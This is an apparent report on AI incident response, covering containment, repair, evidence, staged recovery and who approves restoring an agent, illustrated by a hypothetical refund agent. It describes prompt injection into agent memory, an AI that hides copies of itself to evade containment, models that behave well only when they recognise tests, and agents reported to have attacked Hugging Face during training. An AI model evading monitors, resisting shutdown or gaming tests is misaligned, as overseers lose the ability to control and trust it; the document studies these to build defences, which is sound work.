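Shutting down a model is the surest way to contain it, but this can break every product that depends on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies use, especially if customers would move to a competitor. They propose agreeing on fallbacks with those customers in advance.

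The list also includes measures that go beyond containment. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous capability is a repair, and destroying the model is decommissioning. Grouping these with containment is harmless in a list of options but confusing in an incident record, where each measure leads to a different state.

### Matching the measure to the system

Most operators can't retrain or shut down the model they use, because another company owns it. They do control its prompt, data, memory and tools. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, accordingly matches containment to the design of the system:

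- For a plain chatbot, check inputs, filter outputs and lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are.
- For a chatbot with memory, isolate the session, reset the memory and purge the conversation history.
- For a system that retrieves documents, quarantine the suspect source and check what the software retrieves.
- For an agent, disable its tools and tighten the rules on what it may do.

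These measures are more practical than a general instruction to isolate the system, but one of them, lowering the temperature, is doubtful. It makes a model's most likely answer more common, so if that answer is the harmful one, customers will receive it more often.

CoSAI also classes a return to an earlier model as containment in its summary and as repair in its detailed workflow, and it treats filters the same way. Both uses are legitimate. An engineer can switch to last week's prompt within a minute to stop the harm, before anyone knows whether that prompt is sound. The switch becomes a repair only when evidence shows that the cause is gone.

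Experts still want more of this guidance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists. Frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents came third in its ranking of the most cost-effective security work.

### Where an agent's behaviour can persist

Ending an agent's session rarely ends the incident. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists where each kind of attack can persist. Only attacks through the prompt are confined to the session. Others can survive in the search index, the agent's working files, its access tokens, its memory, other agents or the channel that delivers its updates. The table below is a synthesis of steps for an operator, based on this list.

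| What to contain | First step | What a hurried team may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Revoke the agent's keys and end its open sessions | A copy of the key that another agent holds |
| Network access | Block all outgoing connections except those that responders need | A route through email or a shared folder |
| Queued tasks | Pause the queue and list every job in it | Jobs already with another company |
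| Memory and documents | Stop the agent from reading or writing them | Notes that it has already passed to other agents |
| Dependent systems | Warn their owners and switch to a prepared fallback | Systems still acting on an earlier answer |
| Updates and plug-ins | Freeze the versions in use | A bad component that arrived weeks ago |

The refund agent shows why one containment step is rarely enough. Refunds continued after the incident lead revoked the agent's payment credential, because some were already queued at the payment company. The finance team cancelled that queue to stop the losses, but this also cancelled refunds that customers were owed. Pausing jobs is better when possible, because they can still be inspected, corrected and sent.

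How precisely responders can contain a system depends on earlier preparation. If the refund agent had shared a payment key with the shop's tills, revoking the key would have stopped all sales. Giving each agent its own key, with access only to what its work requires, lets responders contain that agent with little disruption.

CoSAI includes a worked procedure for responding to an attacker who plants false notes in an agent's memory. The operator suspends access to the suspect part of the memory and isolates the session from customers. Security analysts then receive a copy of the memory, the logs and the series of queries that the attacker probably used, and compare the suspect notes with earlier, harmless ones. Repair starts only after this comparison. Somebody deletes or relabels the bad notes, and resets or retrains the agent if the attack has changed how it plans.

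Containment, diagnosis and repair are separate steps in that procedure, but another of CoSAI's procedures has no isolation step. When an injected command comes from a retrieved web page, the operator re-ranks or removes the page and then alerts the security team. If the agent has already saved the command to its memory, it can still follow the command after the page is removed.

### Preserving evidence without prolonging the harm

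CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing the system, including the model's weights and the database that its retrieval software searches. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so an investigator needs the original output, the standing instructions, the user's prompts, the model's settings and version, and a log of every tool it used.

Copying first can be expensive. At the refund agent's average rate of loss, the shop would have lost about £700 during a 20-minute copy. CoSAI's advice is also in tension with its own containment measures, since resetting a memory and purging a conversation history destroy evidence.

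Responders can avoid most of this conflict by choosing measures that don't alter anything they will need later. Revoking a key leaves the agent's memory intact, and blocking its network access preserves the temporary data that switching off its server would erase. The rule could be to stop the agent first unless doing so would destroy evidence, in which case responders copy the evidence first. If people are in danger and only a destructive measure will work, responders have to accept losing the evidence.

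Copies of evidence contain customers' conversations, so they need the same access limits as the originals. If an analyst asks an AI tool to summarise the logs, a command hidden in them may mislead that tool too, so CoSAI recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. CoSAI also acknowledges that nobody can store everything, and advises operators to decide what to keep when they design the system.

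Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate it without delay and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system.

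The restriction applies to investigations, so it does not obviously forbid an emergency stop. How it applies is less clear when an engineer wipes an agent's memory to see whether the fault disappears, because the wipe is both an experiment and a possible repair. The cautious course is to inform the authority first, or to keep the original untouched and experiment on a copy.

### Checking that the harm has stopped

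The incident lead recorded the refund agent as contained after six minutes without a payment. Up to then, 63 customers had received wrong refunds in 115 minutes, or about 0.55 a minute. If refunds had still been leaving independently at that rate, the probability of a six-minute gap would have been

e^(−0.55 × 6) ≈ 4%.

Six minutes was therefore reasonable evidence. If harm happens once a day on average, equally strong evidence would require more than three days without harm. Responders to rare harms need to test the control directly, for example by attempting a payment with the revoked key and confirming that the payment company rejects it. They have to repeat the test for every copy of the agent and every route by which it could act.

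The evidence should come from outside the affected system. Dehghantanha advises this for security tests, where the tested system should never grade itself. Suitable evidence includes records of outgoing network traffic and comparisons of files before and after an action.

Dehghantanha also proposes time-to-contain as a measure of security. In the shop, it would be 45 minutes, counted from the first alert. A team under pressure to improve this figure might declare success early, so the measurement should end only when the checks are complete.

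Operators cannot contain some harms. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with publicly available weights from their framework because most restrictions on such models cannot be enforced. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, limits or consent. A developer can stop offering new downloads, but existing copies still work.

This limits the developer of a released model more than the company that deploys one. If the furniture shop ran its refund agent on a downloaded model, it could still revoke the agent's keys and disconnect it. But if the incident were that the model helps people write malware, the developer could contain only the copies on its own servers. The developer should record the remaining copies as outside its control.

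Released weights can also undermine other companies' containment. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks a powerful model's weights, and users use the model to write attacks that get past a second company's filters. The second company considers limiting its service to approved customers, but the leaked model could help attackers break into those customers' accounts. It therefore withdraws its own model completely until it has trained its defences against the leaked one.

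### Containment does not remove the threat

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containment from what it calls threat neutralization, the removal of the danger. Lifting containment without neutralization restores the original danger. The paper deals with catastrophic incidents, in which containment could mean closing data centres, cutting networks or even shutting down power stations. Its lowest class covers incidents that require responders to disrupt no more than one data centre, which would include every example discussed here.

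The paper recommends different kinds of containment for accidents and adversaries. For accidents, such as several trading agents reacting to each other in a spiral, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are easy to reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. Against an AI system that resists control, it recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in force until someone verifies that the danger has passed. In the paper's most elaborate scenario, such a system hides pieces of itself on consumers' devices and restarts when the news reports that restrictions are easing. That scenario is speculative, but an ordinary scheduled task that runs a week later would pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

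In the first minutes, responders often can't tell an accident from an attack, since either a bad prompt or a hidden command could make an agent overpay. It is safer to let circuit-breakers act automatically in either case but to require evidence before anyone resets them. The paper's suggestion that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis is close to this, and that mode resembles the recovery candidate. The paper also recommends that a broken circuit-breaker leave the system disconnected, which is better suited to an agent that spends money than to a hospital system without a fallback.

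The paper is less consistent about what must happen before recovery. It requires neutralization before anyone lifts containment, but later allows recovery to begin after containment alone. Both can be true if "recovery" means repairing the damage to people and services. The furniture shop could correct its customers' accounts while the agent was still off, but it could not return the agent's payment key because the first recovery candidate still tried to refund too much.

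### Six kinds of repair

CoSAI sorts repairs by whether they change the data, the model, the deployment or the output. The table below regroups them by method and adds what each can leave behind.

| Repair | When it suits | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the model, prompt or configuration | The fault arrived with a recent release | Notes and queued jobs created since the release; older faults that the release had fixed |
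| Add a filter | The harmful input or output is easy to recognise | The cause, and differently worded versions of the same harm |
| Change the prompt | An instruction was missing or misleading | Occasional runs in which the model ignores the new instruction |
| Reduce permissions | The agent had more access than it needed | Poor judgement, which can do harm through the remaining tools |
| Clean the data or memory | Somebody can identify the bad entries | Bad entries that nobody recognised, and copies elsewhere |
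| Retrain the model | The model learned the fault in training | Capabilities that the training only suppresses; new faults |

Engineers who delete a document to clean a system's data usually also have to rebuild its embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, and most retrieval software searches them. Retraining can also be incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability to produce them.

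Memory is harder still. The shop's engineers could delete every note written after 09:00 because they knew when the bad prompt went live. They would have no such cutoff if an attacker had planted a few mild falsehoods over several months. Dehghantanha treats reliably quarantining and rolling back agents' memories as unsolved research problems, and suggests that systems record where each note came from and how far to trust it.

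A filter that hides a harmful answer leaves the cause in place, so by the strict definition it is containment, however long it is used. When no repair exists, an operator may have to rely on filters and narrow permissions indefinitely. For example, no prompt or training method reliably makes a language model ignore every hidden command. In such cases, the operator should record that the cause remains and which controls contain it. Otherwise a later engineer may remove an inconvenient filter without knowing why it is there.

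### Reasons to keep containment and repair apart

Containment is separate from repair because it can usually be done sooner. A responder can revoke a key in seconds, but finding out why the agent misused it may take days. If both had to finish together, the harm would continue during the diagnosis, or responders would rush the diagnosis.

Containment and repair also require different skills. Containment needs somebody who knows which accounts and services an agent uses and is available at any hour. Repair may need the author of the prompt, a data engineer or the company that trained the model. In a small firm one person may do all of it, and keeping the steps separate then means deciding how to contain the system and how to repair it at different times.

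Repair is also a separate step because a quick patch can hide the cause. Suppose the shop had responded to the refunds by adding a filter that blocked any chat message promising more than £20. Customers would have stopped seeing the promises and the monitor that reads conversations would have stopped raising alerts, but the agent would have kept sending the money. A patch like this also changes the system that investigators need to examine. If the team records the incident as contained but not repaired, somebody still has to explain what happened.

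Separating containment from repair has drawbacks. Once the harm has stopped, repair becomes less urgent, and a service may run for weeks with half its functions missing. Teams can also lose information when one hands an incident to another. For some simple faults, such as a wrong number in a configuration file, correcting the mistake is the fastest way to contain the incident. The separation allows this, but the team still has to test the corrected system before calling it repaired.

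### AIR, an agent that responds to its own incidents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, make the best experimental case for joining the steps. AIR stands for Agent Incident Response. It adds a set of rules to an agent, and each rule has three parts:

1. A trigger names the tool whose use activates the rule, such as the tool that runs code.
2. A check describes the incident in ordinary language, for example that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.
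3. A remedy tells the agent what to do, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed.

After each step of a task, AIR looks for rules that match the tool the agent has just used. The agent then inspects its surroundings and decides whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons the task. It also writes a preventive rule, such as one that blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. On later tasks, AIR applies this rule after the agent plans but before it acts.

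Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one operated a web browser. In many tasks the agent refused or was not capable enough to cause an incident, and the researchers left those tasks out. The totals below are sums across the categories in their tables.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Cleaned up | Repeat prevented |
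|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 reversible cases | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, many of which closely resembled dangerous ones. For example, one task was to microwave a potato rather than a fork. AIR also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of them and may never have reached the steps that would have tested the rules.

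The response was fast. These are average times in seconds:

| Agent | The task itself | Detecting the incident | Containing and recovering | Writing the preventive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated home | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

No human team could match this speed, and the preventive rule would be ready before most duty responders had opened the alert. The system also slowed safe tasks, which took 44% longer in the simulated home and 40% longer in the browser. Even in this joint system, writing a rule to prevent the next incident took longer than stopping the current one.

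In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with parts removed. Without written remedies, the agent had to work out its own response. Its success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in the simulated home and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser, and it took about 30% longer. The browser figures correspond to 43 of 44 incidents and 36 of 47, so they may not be directly comparable. If the denominator were 47 in both cases, the rate with remedies would be 91.5%, still a clear improvement.

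The other test measured how well the preventive rules worked. The researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and let AIR add or refine rules after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 in the simulated home, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in the browser. AIR used only 9, 11 and 6 rules, respectively.

### What the AIR results leave unproved

People judged whether each incident had occurred and whether the response was adequate, but Xiao and colleagues do not report whether several judges agreed. Some of their numbers are also hard to reconcile. They say detection rates were low for a few coding faults because the agent did not produce the fault, but they had already excluded tasks that produced no incident. For one type of bug, they count 25 successful preventions but only 19 detections, even though AIR writes a preventive rule only after it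 detects an incident. These problems affect a few of the 25 coding categories and do not change the main result.

There were no false alarms in 85 tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service with a million sessions would wrongly interrupt 35,000 of them. Xiao and colleagues give no false-alarm figure for the code agent, and they do not say how many legitimate plans the new preventive rules blocked. The three rounds repeated the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the rules would handle new ones.

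Irreversible harm is a more basic limit. The researchers scored clean-up in only 7 of the 25 coding categories because the damage in the other 18 could not be undone. Those 18 contain about 78% of the code agent's incidents. AIR checks after each step, so by the time it notices that an agent has posted a confidential file online, strangers may have read it. The preventive rule can only protect against later incidents.

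The most serious concern about AIR is that the agent that made the mistake also decides whether it was one. AIR caught most of the phishing pages and emails that fooled the browser agent, so the agent can sometimes recognise a deception after falling for it. But the paper reports no test in which an attacker also tries to mislead the check. It acknowledges that reliability can fall on complex tasks, and proposes that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person. Models newer than GPT-5 may judge better, but they can still follow bad instructions.

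This arrangement would probably have failed with the refund agent. If asked whether a wrong refund was an incident, the agent would have relied on the same misleading prompt and could have answered no with full confidence. The payments monitor, which never received the prompt, detected the problem.

Some of AIR's remedies would also destroy evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the agent deletes a phishing email from the inbox, along with the sender's details that a security team would want. Moving the email to a locked folder would protect the user just as well.

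### When software may do both

How much to automate depends on how severe the incident is and whether the response can be undone. The table is a synthesis.

| | Response can be undone | Response cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incident | Software stops the harm, cleans up and adds a preventive rule; a person reviews a sample | Software stops the harm; a person approves the clean-up |
| Severe incident | Software stops the harm; people diagnose, repair and approve separately | Software applies a stop that preserves evidence; a person approves every further step |

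Software can handle a misplaced file automatically. Calling an engineer to delete each one would waste her time, and if AIR moved the file to a locked folder, she could restore it later. A leak of medical records is severe even if software can block it in a second, because somebody has to establish how it happened and whom it affected. If the harm is irreversible, automated and human responses both come too late, so the agent needs a limit that applies before it acts.

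Severity is hard to judge from a single task. Each wrong refund in the shop was a minor, correctable error, and software that handled them one at a time would never have detected how much the shop was losing overall. Automated responses therefore need a counter that alerts a person at the fifth similar clean-up in an hour.

AIR's preventive rules can fit this scheme with little change. A rule that only blocks actions may take effect immediately, like a provisional hold, because its worst result is a refused task. It should have an expiry date and be reviewed by a person, since dozens of unreviewed rules could gradually make the agent useless. The agent still may not lift a restriction or declare itself repaired. In the furniture shop, software like AIR might have cut the losses to a few hundred pounds, but someone would still have had to find the sentence in the prompt that caused them.

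## What must be shown before a system counts as restored?

The furniture shop's engineers had a second repair of the refund agent ready at 16:30 on Monday, but the shop did not let the agent pay refunds until 10:00 on Tuesday. The engineers probably believed that this repair worked, but they had also believed that of their first, which failed its tests. Soni (2026) writes in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* that safety claims about agents that modify themselves are almost always "self-graded", and the same is true when a team approves its own repair.

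Whoever decides whether a system is restored will face pressure from everyone else to bring the service back. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company complaining that its sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He was writing about new models, and the pressure is likely to be worse when customers have lost something they were already using.

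The refund agent's clean record since 10:55 doesn't show that it has been fixed either, because with its payment key revoked it could not have made a wrong payment however faulty it was. A repaired system therefore needs its own state, in which people can expose it to the conditions that caused the trouble before they rely on it.

### The circuit breaker

Ordinary software has had such a state since 2007, when Michael Nygard described the circuit breaker in *Release It!* A circuit breaker is a small piece of code between a program and a service it calls, such as a shop's website and its payment system. When the breaker is "closed", calls go through, just as current flows through a closed electrical circuit.

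| Breaker state | What the breaker does | What ends the state | Nearest incident state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Passes every call and counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker | Normal operation |
| Open | Rejects every call at once | A timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open | Contained |
| Half-open | Lets a trial call through | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again | Recovery candidate |

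A circuit breaker's half-open state keeps a service that has just failed from going straight back to full load. But its exit rule, one successful call, is far too weak for an AI system. A crashed server fails nearly every call, so one success is good evidence that it has recovered. An AI system with a fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations would pass the same test 99.9% of the time. A breaker also detects failure only through an error message or a missing reply, so it would miss a wrong refund that the payment system reports as a success.

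The other difference is that a breaker may try again when its timer runs out, since servers often restart by themselves. A bad prompt does not improve with time, so a recovery candidate needs a repair, or evidence that none is necessary. The Ericsson model's period of 14 days without an anomaly is closer to the breaker's timer.

### Returning in stages

The stages below are a synthesis. Each exposes the candidate to something that the earlier stages left out.

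| Stage | What the team does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the recorded incident again, with no real tools attached | Anything that differs from that day |
| Regression tests | Reruns every earlier test, including those from other incidents | Requests that nobody thought of |
| Restricted permissions | Serves real requests, but a person releases each action | What the agent does unsupervised |
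| Limited traffic | Lets the agent act alone in a small random share of sessions | Rare faults and the full load |
| Wider release | Raises the share and the spending limits in steps | Later changes in what customers ask |

The team needs to replay the recording more than once, because a language model's answers vary. The recording also stops being useful once the agent gives a new answer, since the real customer never replied to it. The team then needs a person or another program to play the customer.

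Replay can test the monitors as well as the agent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. That is a large improvement, but the engineers knew what the attack looked like when they built the monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a different attack.

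Soni's method deals with part of this problem. The team writes the acceptance tests before it writes the change, in a form that a computer can mark as pass or fail, and reruns all of them after every change. Each automated check on the safety rules also comes with deliberately broken versions of the system that it must reject, because passing a check that cannot fail is no evidence that the system follows the rules. In the furniture shop, an engineer would run Monday's faulty prompt through the new tests and expect it to fail. If it passed, the second repair's clean result would not show that the fault was fixed.

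Tests also have to resemble the work the system does in deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, and says that an evaluation should match the kind and length of task the model will face. It reports that the model behaved more safely in production afterwards. By this standard, 3,000 short chats would be little evidence of how an agent behaves when it works unattended for eight hours.

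The stages with real customers resemble what *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) calls bounded deployment. The operator limits the system's permissions and connections, keeps a way to roll back, and requires human approval at set points. The shop skipped these stages and went straight from made-up orders to full service. Its £150 limit on each refund made that risk tolerable, but a bank should not skip these stages.

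Stop conditions should be written down before the system serves its first real customer. For the refund agent, one such condition could be a single wrong refund, which would end the trial. Someone must also decide what happens when an alert is ambiguous. OpenAI expects teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

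If the trial ends at the first detected failure, and the monitor catches a fraction *d* of failures, the expected number of failures, including the detected one, is 1/*d*. However common the fault is, that is about one failure for a monitor that catches 95% and ten for a monitor that catches 10%. This assumes that the stop works, so the team has to test that too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes an automatic stop that failed while a training run continued for two and a half hours.

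The system remains a recovery candidate throughout these stages, even if it is serving half the customers. It becomes "restored" when the approver lifts the last restriction imposed because of the incident.

### How many clean sessions are enough?

The chance of *n* clean sessions at a recurrence rate *p* is, as before, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

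(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a team therefore needs about 30,000 clean sessions. The table applies the rule to a service with 100,000 sessions a day.

| Rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Recurrences a day at that rate | Days of testing on 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 | Less than one |
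| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | One every ten days | 3,000, or about eight years |

The right row depends on how much harm one recurrence does. The furniture shop's 3,000 clean conversations put the rate of wrong refunds below about 1 in 1,000. If the agent holds 500 conversations about refunds a day, that allows up to one wrong refund every two days, at an average of £65 each. The shop can accept that. An operator whose agent could injure somebody probably can't, and the last row shows that testing alone will not be enough, so that operator needs to limit what the agent can do.

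Passing a test is weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. A candidate that fails on average once in 10,000 sessions still has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-session test. If a team submits ten such candidates in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. After a failed test, the team should either explain what it changed and why that should matter, or run a longer test.

### Where the calculation breaks down

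The rule of three assumes that the sessions are independent. A team that runs 300 scenarios 100 times each has 30,000 sessions. But if each scenario either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample is 300 and the bound is 1 in 100. Shared memory also makes sessions dependent, since a bad note from one session can affect thousands of later ones.

A failure bound from a clean test also assumes that the test traffic resembles normal use. Suppose a travel company's agent goes wrong only when customers ask about cancelled flights. If these questions make up 2% of a 30,000-session test with no failures, the team has seen 600 relevant conversations, enough to bound the failure rate among them at 1 in 200. If a storm then raises their share to 20%, the overall failure rate could reach 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to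 establish. The team can guard against this by testing many more cancellation questions than usual, which takes little effort.

The third assumption is that somebody would notice a recurrence. If the detector catches only a fraction *d* of recurrences, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so at 50% the team needs 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000. If *d* is zero for this kind of fault, no number is enough. This is a real risk when the team tests with the same monitor that missed the original incident. One way to check the detector is to plant known failures among the sessions. If the team plants 60 and the detector finds them all, its miss rate for similar failures is probably below 5%.

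This calculation fails for attackers because they do not send random traffic. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 defeats the repair. An attacker whose software tries 30,000 rewordings, the same number as the clean sessions that gave the team 95% confidence, has a 95% chance of finding one that works and can then use it in every session. Soni's software blocked all 432 attacks in a standard collection, which bounds the success rate of similar attacks at about 0.7%, but this is much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the software first. Evidence that a repair withstands such attackers has to come from people or programs that try hard to break it, and has to include how much effort they spent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to escape its training environment.

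A model that recognises tests may behave well only during tests. If it recognises 90% of the test sessions and behaves in all of those, 30,000 clean sessions count as only 3,000, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the sessions provide no evidence of how it behaves outside tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this recognition and to set thresholds that block a model from proceeding. Real requests with restricted permissions are harder to recognise as a test than invented ones, which is another reason not to skip that stage.

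### Who should approve the return?

In the six-state table, the service owner approves restoration after someone outside the repair team has reviewed the evidence. The owner knows what customers need but is also responsible for revenue, and so may be inclined to restore service too early. This arrangement therefore suits minor incidents better than serious ones.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for resuming work. It would require structured safety documents before a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, could continue. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls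 the safety case "an aspirational north star" and accepts that the rigour of analysis used in aviation or nuclear power will be harder to achieve for AI models.

A Chinese news report, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), describes how the approval would work. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

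The veto differs from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which a safety group recommends safeguards for deployment and the company's leadership may approve or reject its advice. If three reviewers each independently catch 60% of unsound cases, at least one will catch about 94% of them. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of sound cases, 27% of good repairs will be delayed. Reviewers who read the same documents and answer to the same chief executive are also not independent. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), would add the board and technical staff. He also doubts that completing every item on OpenAI's list would make a sufficient safety case for a much more capable system.

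OpenAI's guidelines cover training, but they can easily be extended to a deployed agent. The furniture shop's case would fit on two pages and cover the claim that wrong refunds occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refund conversations, the cause, the tests, the proof that the faulty version fails them, and the loss if the claim is wrong. A finance reviewer might object that none of the made-up orders had arrived in two parts. For a serious incident, both that reviewer and the service owner should have a veto. If the harm could be permanent, a senior manager from another department should have one too.

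Outsiders can check things that a company's own staff cannot or will not. In 2026, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Whoever finds a fault is well placed to test the repair and should be allowed to do so. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes this arrangement but judges it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

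### Approval that depends on current evidence

An approval can also go stale. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to tie an agent's authority to the evidence that currently supports it. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*),

where *Xₜ* is the present condition of the agent and its surroundings. A test report can be genuine and recent, and so valid, yet describe last month's model and so not apply. The software works out which safety claims the eligible evidence still supports, then sets the agent's permissions accordingly. They can shrink and recover, but never exceed a ceiling that the responsible person has set.

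An agent's authority can shrink because conditions have changed, even if the agent has not. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's tests assumed a calm market. When prices start to swing violently, those tests no longer apply, and the agent can no longer trade without human approval. The travel company could use the same mechanism in a storm, reducing its agent's permissions once cancellations make up a larger share than they did in the tests.

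Each change of authority also gets a new version number. If a trade is queued under version 41 and version 42 then lowers the limit, the last checkpoint rejects the trade before it reaches the market. This check might have caught the refunds that kept going out from the furniture shop after the lead revoked the agent's key, but only if the payment company, which held the queue, had performed it.

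Shajari tested the design only in trading, with a simulated broker, and does not claim that it prevents harm elsewhere. Whether authority should recover automatically depends on what caused the incident. Automatic recovery is reasonable after a data feed drops out and returns, because the cause is known and visibly gone. After an incident caused by the agent itself, it is safer to follow Soni's rule, which lets software tighten its own policy but requires a person's approval to loosen it.

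### A working service and a removed cause

Thirty thousand clean sessions support the claim that a fault is now rare, but its cause may remain and an unusual request may still trigger it. To show that the cause is gone, the team must run an experiment on the cause itself. According to Bu, OpenAI wants investigators to use ablation, removing one component at a time to see whether the behaviour disappears, or to resample the model's outputs. In the furniture shop, an engineer could test both prompts with both the cleaned and the uncleaned memory. If only the old prompt with the cleaned memory passes, both the sentence and the notes were at fault.

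The service owner may restore a system even if the cause of the incident remains, provided that this is recorded. Which measures should stay in place afterwards depends on the cause.

| Cause | What should outlast restoration |
|---|---|
| Removed | The replay, as a permanent test; closer monitoring until the watch period ends |
| Still present, but a control blocks it | The control, a named owner for it, and regular tests that it works |
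| Unknown | Reduced permissions, human approval of irreversible actions, and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause |

Under the rules set out earlier, a restored system has no remaining restrictions from the incident. If a control needs to stay, it therefore has to become part of the system's approved normal design, and removing it should need the same approval as any other risky release. OpenAI has done something similar in training, and its standing policy is now to keep its frontier models off the live internet.

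Monitoring after restoration adds to the evidence. Two weeks at 500 refund conversations a day would give the furniture shop another 7,000. If all were clean, the combined 10,000 would put the bound at about 1 in 3,300. The payments monitor, which caught the fault, should stay in place permanently.

### The cost of a long test

Long tests can hurt the people who rely on a service. Thapa and colleagues point out that security research often assumes engineers can test a system offline, but power, water and hospital systems have to run continuously, and their operators get few chances to test. Telling these operators to collect 30,000 clean sessions before restoring service may be useless or even harmful.

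Some of the delay is avoidable. Automated tests run in parallel, and the furniture shop completed its 3,000 tests overnight. Live stages take longer, but customers receive a limited service during them.

When the service is essential, it makes sense to compare the repaired system with whatever would replace it. Suppose nurses who sort emergency patients by hand make a dangerous mistake with 3 patients in 1,000, and the system's mistakes are equally severe. The hospital then needs to show only that the system does better than 3 in 1,000, which takes about 1,000 clean cases instead of 30,000. It has to count every dangerous mistake, including those unrelated to the incident. It should also consider that one faulty system can misjudge a whole ward in the same way at once, which separate nurses are less likely to do.

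This argument is open to abuse, since almost every manager thinks their service is essential. A manager should have to produce the fallback's error rate, or at least a defensible estimate, before getting a shorter test. Approval for a shorter test should list the missing evidence and expire on a fixed date, when the system returns to restricted use unless the remaining tests are complete.

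## When should a system be decommissioned instead of restored?

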